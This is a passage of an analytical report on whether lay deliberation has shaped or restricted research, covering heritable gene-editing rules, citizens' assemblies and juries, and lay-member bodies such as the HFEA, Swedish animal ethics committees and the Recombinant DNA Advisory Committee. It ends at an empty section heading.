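The Washington statement did not stop He Jiankui. Chinese investigators found that he had assembled his team in June 2016, six months after the statement, and had begun recruiting couples in March 2017. He claimed that a hospital ethics committee had approved the work, but the hospital denied it, and the investigators concluded that he had forged the documents.

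On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences for the same offence. China's 2003 guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. China made implanting them a specific crime in 2021.

Campaigners wrote in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers* (2018) that He Jiankui had violated the summit's requirement for societal consensus, which was meant to show that scientists could regulate themselves. A news report that the Center republished said that some scientists had hoped the organisers would call for a global moratorium. The organisers condemned him, but in the same statement they proposed a pathway to trials instead.

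One violation does not prove that a norm is useless, since laws against theft also fail to stop every thief. It matters more how many other scientists would have tried, and there is a little evidence that some hold back. In a column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Boston journalist described scientists who privately thought it was time to relax about editing embryos but were too timid to say so. The journalist thought they had the fate of the "once-jailed" He Jiankui in mind, so some of their silence is due to a Chinese court, not the academies. But the summits may have strengthened scientists' fear of their colleagues' disapproval, which is hard to tell apart from fear of prison.

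### What the law forbids

Many countries, including Germany, had banned heritable editing before anyone could do it. In 2019, Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?* counted more than 40 countries besides the United States that had outlawed the practice. The summits cannot have caused the older bans, though they may have discouraged governments from repealing them.

The United States has no such ban. Instead, Congress attaches a condition, called a rider, to the annual budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. A company must send the FDA an application before it can test a new drug or biological product on people. The rider forbids the agency to spend money on receiving applications for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification", so no such trial can lawfully begin.

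The rider reaches further than the old freeze on federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation, because private companies also need the FDA's permission for a trial. But it does not stop privately funded laboratory work on embryos that nobody will implant. *Sen. Cornyn Letter to HHS on Embryonic Gene Editing* (Cornyn, 2025), a Republican senator's letter to the health department, also points out that Congress bars using federal research money to modify embryos.

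The Washington summit did not inspire the rider, since the House bill appeared on 17 June 2015, almost six months before the summit, as Reardon (2015) reported in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*. The bill would also have required the FDA to set up a committee including religious experts to review a report on embryos with three genetic parents. That would have given non-scientists a formal role, but only as advisers and on a related question.

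A House subcommittee dropped the rider in 2019, but two weeks later, on 4 June, the full Appropriations Committee restored it with support from both parties after a brief meeting. According to Scientific American, scientists and ethicists who opposed the rider argued that without it, the FDA would simply review these requests as it reviews other new therapies. Robert Aderholt, the Alabama Republican who had introduced the rider, replied that there were "too many unknowns". Some Democrats who had earlier seemed willing to drop it said that Congress should debate the underlying ethics.

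These politicians were lay people, like Cambridge's councillors, but had much more power. They spent far less time on the evidence than the Cambridge board did, and some of them had complained that Congress adopted the original rider without debate.

Congress must also renew the rider regularly. It appears in Section 734 of the spending bill for the 2027 fiscal year, which the House passed on 4 June 2026, according to the law firm analysis *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026). The House then passed a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026). Stopgaps normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the rider should still be in force in early December 2026. It will lapse if Congress leaves it out of the next law.

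### Companies and a ten-year moratorium

By 2026 the technique had moved closer to use. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported that researchers had edited embryos with base editing, which often works better than earlier CRISPR methods. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million from investors in 2025 to study whether heritable editing could be safe.

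Another entrepreneur, Cathy Tie, who was once married to He Jiankui, closed her startup Manhattan Genomics less than a year after launching it and started another, according to a March newsletter (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). Her new company, Origin Genomics in New York, wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the company was testing its technology on cells.

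*Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026), by campaigners at the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that Tie has suggested getting round the FDA through several states' "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use treatments the agency has not approved. Legislators wrote the early versions for people with terminal illnesses, and it is far from clear that a court would apply them to an embryo. If a court did, editing could move to the most permissive state, much as some recombinant DNA work left Cambridge.

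In May 2025 two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry alliance called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They had a professional interest in a moratorium, because their members develop non-heritable treatments and another scandal could turn the public against the whole field. The proposal has the advantage of a clear end date, but the moratorium could expire without anyone having asked whether the public agrees to heritable editing.

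*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) describes a medical journal article in which Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argue for enforceable scientific and ethical standards under international oversight. Governments would need to agree on such standards, and none of the summits tried to arrange that.

In 2024 South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council included a section on heritable editing in its guidelines. It withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation. No country explicitly permits heritable editing, and the council has said that neither its guidelines nor South African health law authorises it as therapy.

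The meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began that consultation but did not decide whether to allow editing. Donrich Thaldar, a legal scholar at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argued there that heritable editing falls within the reproductive freedom the constitution protects. If the courts agreed, public disapproval would not be enough to justify a ban.

### Did the summits shape the rules or keep the public out?

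The summits' defenders can argue that voluntary statements often work by influencing what governments, funders and professions consider normal. The Hong Kong organisers could say that He Jiankui had broken "international norms" partly because the Washington summit had stated those norms. The South African objectors demanded wide consultation before any decision, much as the 2020 commission had recommended.

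The influence test is hard to meet because many of the restraints already existed. National bans and the rider were in place, and the NIH had announced in April 2015 that it would not fund the editing of human embryos. China's criminal law changed after a scandal that the statements had failed to prevent. South Africa's council may have been responding to local critics with little thought for the summits. The case for influence would be stronger if legislators or ethics committees had cited the statements when they refused a proposal, or if scientists testified that the statements had led them to drop one.

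Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, and Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, are much more critical. They argue that experts kept control of the question while invoking the public. In their view, Asilomar set the pattern in 1975, when scientists reduced a broad argument about the purposes of research to a narrower one about hazards they knew how to manage. They say this pattern leaves the public to react to an agenda that experts set. In 2018 they proposed a global observatory to gather a much wider range of views on what gene editing is for.

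Campaigners made a similar complaint about the London summit. The French magazine Inf'OGM reported that the coalition Stop Designer Babies was disappointed by the lack of concrete discussion of the technology's values and social meaning. The magazine's writer agreed that the participants had mostly asked how to use heritable editing and hardly ever why.

The wording of the statements largely supports Jasanoff and Hurlbut. Within three years, the organisers had dropped public agreement from their criteria, without any evidence that the public had been consulted and had changed its mind. They proposed a pathway to trials just after learning of the twins, when one might have expected them to ask for more public control. Researchers sought considered judgements from lay people outside the summits, through citizens' juries and plans for a global assembly.

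Their account fits the 2023 London statement less well. If the experts had only been clearing the way for trials, they probably would not have dropped the pathway and made legal permission a minimum condition. That condition left the decision with legislatures, which experts do not control, as Aderholt's rider had already shown.

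## Have citizens' assemblies decided what research may be done?

No citizens' assembly appears to have stopped a research programme. Assemblies have shaped some contentious laws, but their sponsors have seldom asked them whether particular research should be allowed. Organisers have put that kind of question to smaller citizens' juries on genome editing. Most jurors wanted the work to continue under conditions, and in two countries they supported research that the rules prohibited.

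### Selection by lottery

The Danish organisers advertised for volunteers and picked about 15. Assembly organisers try to reach people who would never answer an advertisement, so they usually hold two draws. They first send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses or telephone numbers. They then draw members from the people who accept, using quotas so that the members resemble the census population in age, sex, region and education.

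This method prevents officials from choosing the members themselves, as the city manager did in Cambridge, and makes it hard for campaign groups to fill the seats. Most people decline the invitation, so the members are not a perfect cross-section of the public. Quotas can correct imbalances in traits such as age and sex, but not the overrepresentation of people who enjoy public meetings.

Choosing members by lottery lets an assembly claim to represent the public but gives it no power. The assembly reports to whoever commissioned it, and what happens next depends mostly on what they promised beforehand.

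### Ireland's referendum and France's climate convention

Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 is the usual example of success. Since 1983 the Irish constitution had given a fetus a right to life equal to that of the pregnant woman, and only a referendum could change it. In July 2016 parliament decided to convene 99 citizens under a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, to consider abortion and four other subjects. It also decided that a committee of both houses would examine their advice on abortion and that the government would respond to each recommendation.

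The members spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 87 per cent of those voting opposed keeping the constitutional provision unchanged, and 64 per cent wanted abortion to be lawful without restriction as to reason, most of them with a time limit. The parliamentary committee took its own evidence and recommended access without restriction up to 12 weeks, which was narrower than the assembly's position. On 25 May 2018 voters removed the provision by 66.4 per cent to 33.6.

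Ireland might well have held a referendum anyway, since polls already showed that the public favoured some reform. The assembly most likely influenced the scope of the change, because many politicians had been discussing only narrow exceptions, such as fatal abnormalities. Two other bodies could reject the assembly's proposal, and the voters made the binding decision.

President Emmanuel Macron made a much bolder promise to France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, saying he would pass its proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The 150 members met over seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and ministers and parliament weakened many of the others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law of August 2021 set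 the limit at two and a half. In early 2021 the members rated the government's handling of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. Pfeffer found that about one in three proposals had some effect.

The Irish parliament's promise about procedure proved more useful to the citizens than Macron's larger promise about results. The parliament had promised only to consider the advice and reply, which it could do without agreeing. Macron had promised to set aside his own judgement on 149 measures, many of them expensive, and nobody could hold him to it.

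### Bioethics consultations in France

France comes closest to legally requiring public deliberation before research rules change. Since 2011 its public health code has required a public debate, the *États généraux de la bioéthique*, before the government proposes a reform of bioethics law. The national ethics advisory committee (CCNE) organises the debate, which must include a panel of citizens who receive training and write an opinion. According to minutes of the parliamentary science office published by the Assemblée nationale, CCNE must hold a debate at least every five years even if no reform is planned.

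The requirement fixes the timing, but several bodies still handle the public's opinion before it reaches a bill. After the 2018 debate, CCNE gave its summary to three ministries and to OPECST, the parliamentary office that had organised the 1998 conference on modified crops. The law required OPECST to assess the summary, and it met to examine that assessment on 4 July 2019 (Assemblée nationale, 2019), more than a year after receiving the summary and only 20 days before the government presented its bill.

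CCNE also added its own views. A representative told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale that CCNE had stayed strictly neutral during the debate and afterwards decided to publish an opinion on the reform. *Le CCNE dit oui à la PMA et aux diagnostics prénataux*, an article in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, shows that this opinion went well beyond reporting the public's views. It supported publicly funded genetic testing for anyone of reproductive age, and it asked for no change to the law on end-of-life care, although the public debate had reached a consensus that conditions for the dying needed to improve.

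Embryo research hardly came up in the 2018 debate. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Bioéthique fin d'une consultation citoyenne dominée par les sujets sur l'AMP* reported that a quarter of the events covered assisted reproduction and another quarter genomics, while between one and five events dealt with stem cells and embryo research, which the newspaper called very technical. The citizens' panel, 22 people who trained over four weekends, gave opinions only on the end of life and genetic screening. CCNE's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, conceded that activists had at times monopolised the discussion of reproduction, and regretted that the events had reached too few people in rural France and the suburbs.

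The law that followed, in August 2021, nevertheless changed the rules on embryo research considerably. Scientists no longer needed authorisation to work on embryonic stem cells and only had to declare their projects. The law also lifted a ban on creating genetically modified embryos for research, and limited the development of any embryo in the laboratory to 14 days. CCNE had itself recommended separate rules for stem cells and embryos. The government had consulted the public as the law required, but these changes came from scientists, expert bodies and parliament, and owe little to lay deliberation.

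The 2026 round was larger, but the organisers again gave the citizens' panel subjects other than the limits on research. Thirty people drawn by lot met for three three-day sessions between February and April, according to CCNE's *Synthèse Avis du Comité citoyen des États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026). CCNE ran the panel with the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the advisory chamber that had hosted the climate convention. The panel considered the questions closest to everyday medicine, namely whether France should allow open access to genetic tests and how far doctors should go in treating a patient. Members of parliament reviewed how the 2021 law was working, including its rules on embryo research, in OPECST's *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (2026).

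CCNE has since published its own opinion, number 153, which it calls a "compass" for the next bioethics law. CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* reports 330 events with about 20,000 participants and 118 national hearings. The round has not yet produced a law, so it is too early to tell whether the panel's advice on genetic tests will have any effect.

### Citizens' juries on genome editing

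Australia and Britain each held a four-day citizens' jury on editing human genes. Australia's met in Canberra in June 2021, with 23 members chosen to reflect the country's range of opinions as well as its demography. The organisers asked the jurors in what circumstances, if any, they would accept such editing. Nicol and colleagues report in *Genome editing: formulating an Australian community response* that the majority was "cautiously optimistic" and thought editing should be used only to relieve suffering, improve quality of life and reduce deaths in childhood. They were warier of heritable editing, and wanted more research and public engagement before anyone considered using it.

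The Australian jury was more permissive about research than the law was. It recommended allowing genome editing research on human embryos under strict oversight, including research on embryos created by fertilisation for that purpose, a practice Australian law then prohibited. The jurors had not fully discussed creating embryos for research during the four days, so the organisers returned to the question in interviews and in an online forum that ten jurors attended. Some still found the practice unacceptable, but the majority reasoned that heritable editing could never become safe without such research.

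The British jury met near Cambridge in September 2022, organised by Wellcome Connecting Science, which is based on a genome research campus. All 21 jurors had personal experience of genetic disease, as patients, carriers or relatives. Patient organisations publicised the jury, 95 eligible people applied, and the organisers selected members using quotas and a random number generator. They chose people affected by genetic disease because these would be the first, and perhaps the only, people offered embryo editing if it became legal. The jurors were lay people in that they did not work in genetics, but they had far more at stake than the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had in 1976.

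The organisers asked the jury whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. Some jurors protested that the word "any" made it hard to answer no. The organisers also told the jury to assume that editing would one day be perfectly accurate, which set aside the safety problems behind much of the caution of the germline summits' organisers.

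Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) records a final vote of 17 to 4 in favour. The jury attached 15 recommendations. It wanted editing to be available only to people with no alternative, free through the public health service, and limited to conditions defined in a clear framework. Members also called for protection against discrimination for people who used the technique and for those who refused it. A minority could not support editing while society treated disabled people unequally.

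*A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing* (Thaldar, Shozi et al., 2022) describes a shorter exercise in South Africa, in which 30 people met on Zoom over three evenings. An overwhelming majority supported heritable editing to prevent genetic disease and to give children immunity to tuberculosis or HIV, provided it was safe and effective. Large majorities opposed using it for enhancement. The researchers used these results to argue that South Africa should urgently revise its national guidelines, which prohibited research on heritable editing.

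The South African group was not very typical of the public. The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements and admitted only people who answered every question in an entrance exam correctly. Some candidates took the exam more than 100 times. The group's verdict also matched policy principles that Thaldar and others had already published. This doesn't make the participants' opinions insincere, but people keen enough to pass an exam on genome editing might be expected to favor it.

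### Did deliberation make people more permissive?

The British jury, which provides the best figures, voted on the question three times. At the end of the second day, 16 members said yes, two said no and three did not know. On the third and fourth days, members gave anonymous scores from 0 (the government should never consider changing the law) to 10 (the government should be debating a change now).

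| Score | Jurors on day 3 | Jurors on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 5 | 13 |
| 7 or 8 | 11 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 2 |

The jurors' average score rose from about 7.4 to 8.2 overnight, but almost nobody changed sides. Nineteen were above the midpoint on both days and two were below it. The increase came from supporters who wanted the government to act sooner. The official count of 17 to 4 makes the jury look more divided than it was, because the four include two who scored 6, which on the scale meant uncertain but leaning towards yes.

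The jurors first voted after hearing two days of speakers, so these figures do not show how much taking part changed their minds overall. Thaldar and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 76 per cent of British adults felt positively about heritable editing to correct a disorder. The jury's first vote was also 76 per cent in favour. The groups and questions were very different, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that many jurors may have arrived in favour.

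The Australian researchers had a better design for measuring change. They surveyed the jurors before, during and after the event, and recruited a control group of 21 similar people who did not attend. The jury's interim report describes a substantial change in jurors' positions, tending towards greater interest and acceptance. It also notes that participants wanted more time and more critical views from the witnesses. If most of the seven experts who gave presentations were enthusiasts, some of the change could reflect the choice of speakers rather than deliberation.

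Even so, the juries all favoured allowing research, as did the Cambridge review board, which began amid talk of a complete ban and ended by unanimously letting the research continue. Meeting scientists and patients may have made the work seem less alien. Jurors may also have proposed conditions, rather than a ban, because the organisers asked for conditions. Some British jurors also worried that delay would take options away from future generations, an argument people seldom hear in debates about hazards. Separating these explanations would require several juries on the same question, with different witnesses and a vote before the first session.

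### Who answered the juries

The *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* (Curato, Parry and van Dijk, 2023) points out that no regulator or parliamentary body had commissioned the jury, so nobody expected a direct response from one. The jurors presented their recommendations to the director of Wellcome Connecting Science, which had set their question. A speaker interviewed for the evaluation thought the jury would have very little direct effect because ministers had other priorities. One juror expected other people to twist the recommendations to serve "selfish aims".

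Two of the Australian jurors presented the jury's findings to a group of people who make decisions on medical science policy, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?*. The University of Canberra, whose researchers helped to run the jury, says that the gene technology regulator and the national health research council received the report well, but their response did not commit either agency to anything.

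One Australian recommendation did become law. The jury supported mitochondrial donation, which gives a child a donor's mitochondria instead of its mother's faulty ones, and parliament legalised it in 2022. But the government had introduced the bill in March 2021, three months before the jury met, so in Vrydagh's terms the advice coincided with an existing plan.

### The global assembly

The organisers of the Washington summit had asked for "broad societal consensus" without saying how to find it. In September 2020, Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues proposed one way in *Science*. People from around the world would meet for a week or more, hear experts and advocates, deliberate in small groups and then together, and write a report. An advisory committee would check that the information they received was balanced.

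The proposers suggested that the assembly consider whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing, not decide whether to allow heritable editing. Dianne Nicol, an Australian law professor and one of the proposers, said in a statement published by Wellcome Connecting Science that she did not think the goal should be to settle whether to prohibit heritable editing. Her caution is understandable, since there is no world government to enforce a ban and a few dozen people would have had a weak mandate to impose one. But with that limit, the assembly could not have supplied the consensus that the summit had made a condition.

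The project won a grant from the Australian Research Council, according to Science in Public, and a production company planned to film it for a documentary series called *Mutant*. The participation charity Involve explained that the British jury was one of the project's national components. The global meeting, which was supposed to draw the national juries' work together, seems never to have taken place. *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science* (2024) still called it "proposed, yet-to-be-implemented", and there is no sign that it has met since.

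### Why no assembly has stopped research

Sponsors seldom ask assemblies about research. Governments usually convene them on matters that voters already care about. Even in France, where the law requires the government to consult the public, neither of the last two citizens' panels was asked about embryo research. Cost may also discourage organisers. The Australian government granted its project A$460,000, or A$20,000 per juror, although the money also paid for surveys and interviews.

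The French conference of 1998 came too late, after companies had already developed the crops. The genome editing juries met too early, when heritable editing was not safe enough to use and both Britain and Australia already prohibited it. If the jurors had voted no, the law would have stayed the same. They could change something only by recommending that governments loosen the rules, so these juries fail the readiness test regardless of their influence.

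Nobody had a duty to respond to the juries, so if they had asked for a halt, a minister could have ignored them without giving reasons. The Irish assembly shows that a duty to reply can be enough to get advice acted on. But many politicians were glad to share responsibility for a decision on abortion, and few feel that kind of pressure over a laboratory technique.

The juries provide little support for the assumption, common to all these explanations, that lay members would have stopped research if given the chance. Given four days and a real say in the conditions, most members wanted the research to continue. Members disagreed about who would benefit and who would be left out, and a minority thought those problems serious enough to justify waiting. To find out whether an assembly would ever refuse, a sponsor would have to choose lawful research that is about to begin, draw the members from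 the general public, and let critics help pick the witnesses.

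## Can a permanent body with lay members refuse research?

The genome editing jurors' role ended once they gave their advice, but a permanent committee can review each new proposal. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility treatment and research on human embryos, also has more power than those jurors had, because experimenting on a human embryo without its licence is a crime. The law requires most of its board members to be lay people. Yet from 2004 to 2014 it granted 158 research licences and refused four. Committees in Sweden and the United States have also turned down few proposals.

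### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). No British law covered research on the embryos that IVF made available, so in 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, lists doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian among its members, so it was a mixed body rather than a lay one. The committee took evidence from about 300 individuals and organisations in the field, and the public sent 695 letters and submissions. *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, an article on this history, notes that the committee never published the evidence or showed how it had influenced the recommendations.

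In July 1984 the committee recommended allowing research under licence until the fourteenth day after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about that time. Before then an embryo can still split into twins and has no nervous system, so the members could rule out suffering. Three of the sixteen members opposed all embryo research, and four others opposed creating embryos for the purpose. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the fourteen-day limit to a 1979 report by the US government's short-lived Ethics Advisory Board.

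Parliament nearly banned embryo research instead. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have ended it, and opponents defeated the bill only by using up the time for debate. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that year. Scientists had lobbied hard between the two votes, so the committee was not solely responsible for the change. But a fixed limit gave hesitant members something they could vote for, and the committee probably protected embryo research more than it restrained it.

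In 1990 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for close to 14 days, so the limit did not restrain research for its first quarter of a century and fails the readiness test for that period. In 2016 two teams, one British and one American, grew embryos to about that age and stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The law required the British team to stop, but the American team was following an international norm, so the limit had some force even without a statute. In a briefing for Parliament in June 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, said that scientists were now destroying embryos at the limit because the law required it, not because the embryos could not survive.

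### Who decides on a licence

The HFEA took up its full powers in August 1991. Warnock's committee had argued that the public would trust the regulator only if "the lay interest" was "well established" (quoted in HFEA, *Embryo research in the UK*, 2011). The Act therefore requires a lay chair and deputy chair. Doctors, embryo researchers and people who have funded such research must make up at least a third, but less than half, of the other members. The present board has 14 members (HFEA, *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026*, 2026), so nine or ten must be lay.

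The health secretary appoints all of HFEA's members. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) define a lay member as someone who has never been a registered doctor, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or had a direct part in funding research on them. A professor of medical law or a plant geneticist would qualify. The rule keeps out people with a direct stake, but it doesn't produce a cross-section of the public.

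Outside scientists first review whether each research application fits a purpose the law allows, whether the research matters, whether someone has already done it, and whether it needs human embryos. A Licence Committee of up to seven members then decides by simple majority. At least three must attend, nobody may abstain, and a tied vote means no licence. When the HFEA described the process in 2011, a lay member chaired the committee that handled research, to stop scientists' interests from dominating it. Each licence covered one project for up to three years.

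The committee's discretion is narrow. Parliament has listed the acceptable purposes (eight in 2011), such as learning about serious diseases or the causes of miscarriage. The committee decides whether a project serves one of them, whether embryos are necessary, and whether donors have given proper consent. Its members cannot reject a lawful and well-justified project because they find it distasteful. The standing orders also let a panel of HFEA staff handle renewals, so the committee might see a project only once.

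### The record of refusals

The HFEA refused four applications in 162 decisions, a rate of about 2.5 per cent. The refusal figures come from a written answer to a parliamentary question, republished by the website Parallel Parliament. Three of the four refusals were in 2004, and over the next ten years the HFEA refused one application and granted 137.

The totals are uncertain. A second answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments*, gives three licences in 2012, five in 2013 and seven in 2014, while the first gives 16, four and nine. The first may include renewals, but that would not explain why its 2013 figure is lower.

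Of the 30 licences from 2012 to 2015 covered by the second answer, the HFEA issued four to projects that still lacked ethical approval, on the condition that the researchers not start until they had it. That is about one licence in eight, well above the refusal rate, but the condition enforced a procedure and did not change the science.

The HFEA has also delayed research that it later approved. On 7 November 2006 it received applications from King's College London and Newcastle University to put human genetic material into animal eggs from which most of the animal's own genetic material had been removed. Decisions normally took up to three months, but the HFEA spent much of 2007 consulting the public and approved both projects in January 2008, about 14 months after receiving the applications. The consultation delayed both teams by most of a year. Parliament's Select Committee on Science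 and Technology examined the delay in its *Fifth Report*.

### Mitochondrial donation, from consultation to law

Mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy, and a child inherits them only from its mother. If they are faulty, the child may have weak muscles or lose its sight or hearing, and in the most severe cases it dies young. The HFEA estimated that about 3,500 people in the UK were affected. To keep a mother from passing on the disease, doctors can remove the chromosomes from a donor's egg, replace them with the mother's, and then fertilise the egg. They can also fertilise the mother's egg first and move both parents' chromosomes a few hours later. Either way, the child gets a very small amount of DNA from the donor.

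By 2010 researchers working under an HFEA licence had shown that the second method was possible, and some of the resulting embryos developed for six to eight days. Using the method to start a pregnancy was still illegal, but in 2008 Parliament had given ministers the power to permit it by regulation.

In 2012 the government asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought. The HFEA held workshops at which the same people met twice, surveyed about 1,000 others, and organised open meetings and a discussion with patients. It also published a questionnaire, which drew more than 1,800 responses. In March 2013 it told ministers that the public generally supported the treatment, provided it was safe enough and carefully regulated.

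The health department then published draft regulations in 2014, and most of the roughly 1,850 people and organisations that responded opposed them. Ministers went ahead anyway. They could fairly say that an organised campaign can dominate an open consultation, whereas the HFEA had chosen its workshop and survey participants to reflect the population. But a government that runs several exercises can also rely on the one it likes best, and this government had not said in advance which would count.

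On 3 February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords followed three weeks later by 280 to 48. They took effect that October. The HFEA waited for a further safety review before letting clinics apply in December 2016. The Newcastle team reported the first eight births in July 2025.

The consultation probably delayed nobody, because the HFEA's scientific advisers were asking for more experiments throughout. Its influence is harder to judge, because ministers were already considering the change. In Vrydagh's terms, the advice mostly coincided with an existing plan, although members of Parliament might have been more nervous without it. The safeguards were more than a formality, since the HFEA must still approve the treatment for each named patient. It considered three applications in 2025-26 and approved them all.

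### The proposal for a 30-day limit

In November 2024 the HFEA's board recommended extending the 14-day limit to 28 days. Its chief executive later explained that the board had acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research and that others want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before going further, but on balance it favoured the change. Like the genome editing juries, the HFEA, which has a lay majority, wanted to allow more than the law did. It could not make the change itself because only Parliament can alter the limit.

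Two public dialogues considered the same question. In 2023, 70 people spent 15 hours on it, and most supported extending or modifying the rule, according to BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14 day embryo research limit extension*. *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025, since updated), a page from the publicly funded dialogue programme Sciencewise, describes the second dialogue. It began with discussions with 129 people from 21 groups, many of them rarely heard in research policy. A Citizens' Summit of about 100 people then met six times in February and March 2026 and heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith.

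The organisers offered the summit three options: keep the limit, move it, or replace it with decisions on each project. They did not ask for a vote. Most participants wanted a fixed limit in law but disagreed about where to put it, and they treated the capacity to feel pain as a line that research must not cross.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which had commissioned the dialogue with Sciencewise, recommended a maximum of 30 days. That would let scientists watch the closing of the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord. Anyone wanting to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition. The council said these safeguards reflected what participants cared about. Participants did care about a legal limit and strong oversight, but the 30-day figure came from the council's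 expert working group.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, objects that the public heard about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from it. She also suspects that the original rule was only symbolic, because scientists began calling for an extension as soon as they could reach the limit. Norah Fogarty, who studies early embryos at King's College London, welcomed the report for bringing the public back into what she considers an ethical question rather than a scientific one.

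The limit remains 14 days for now. The HFEA's annual report says that reform of the law made no progress in 2025-26. In the HFEA's *Authority papers* (2026), the chief executive identifies two bills of interest in the government's new programme, one on the health service and one on regulation and growth, but does not link either to the limit.

Some research has moved outside the HFEA's control without leaving Britain. Scientists can grow structures from stem cells that mimic an early embryo. British law does not clearly treat these models as embryos, so research on them needs no HFEA licence and follows a voluntary 2024 code. The Nuffield Council wants the law to keep the models separate from embryos, partly because an Australian legal interpretation that treated them as embryos has effectively halted research on them there. A statute's definitions can therefore affect which research goes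 ahead more than a committee's decisions do.

### Swedish animal ethics committees

Lay members in Sweden have to judge whether an experiment is worth doing, a broader question that the UK Parliament keeps from the HFEA. Anyone in Sweden who wants to experiment on animals needs approval from a regional ethics committee. Each committee has a legally trained chair. Half the ordinary members are researchers or people who work with laboratory animals, and the other half are lay people, including some from animal welfare organisations. The committees began in 1979 as advisory bodies, and their decisions became binding in 1998.

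Members must weigh the expected benefit of an experiment against the suffering it causes. A lay member needs no training in pharmacology to think that a new cosmetic ingredient, for example, is not worth much pain. The lay members cannot win a vote alone, but with the chair's support they could refuse an experiment.

The committees can refuse research, but they have rarely done so at any point in the system's history. The changes they ask for mostly concern how researchers treat the animals, such as better pain relief or killing a suffering animal sooner. These changes help the animals but leave the purpose of the research unchanged. This may be partly because the lay members rely on the applicant, and on the scientists on the committee, to explain what the experiment could achieve. Researchers can also appeal a refusal to a central committee, so refusing an application makes more work for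 a local committee than approving it.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The expert committee that advised the NIH on recombinant DNA in the 1970s later became the main public forum for gene therapy. It gained nonscientists at the end of 1978, when it grew to 25 members, about a third of them from outside the field. Researchers at institutions with NIH funding needed its approval, and the NIH director's, before putting altered genes into a patient. The members discussed each trial in open session, with the press in the room. The first gene therapy trial they approved began in September 1990, and they had reviewed more than a hundred by the time they lost their power of approval.

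Formally the committee only advised the director, who could act without its approval. In December 1992 Bernadine Healy, then the director, did not wait for the committee before letting a doctor treat a woman dying of brain cancer. In 1996 her successor, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee because the FDA reviewed the same trials. After protests he kept it, but in 1997 he took away its power to approve trials and left it to discuss the novel ones.

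Two years later, in September 1999, the death of 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania showed how much the committee's advice could matter. The committee had reviewed the trial in 1995. Some members were worried about sending the altered virus straight to the liver, and the researchers agreed to put it into a vein instead. They later went back to the liver with the FDA's agreement, and the committee had no say in the change. Nobody can know whether using a vein would have saved him. But because the committee had approved the trial, a table of refusals would miss that it had changed the most dangerous step.

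The NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials in 2019 and made it a general adviser on new technologies. Local biosafety committees, which reserve seats for outsiders, still approve laboratory work and gene therapy trials at each institution. Since June 2025 the NIH has required institutions to post these committees' minutes online, so anyone can now start to count how often a committee sends a proposal back. Before that, they had to ask each institution for its records.

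### What a low refusal rate means

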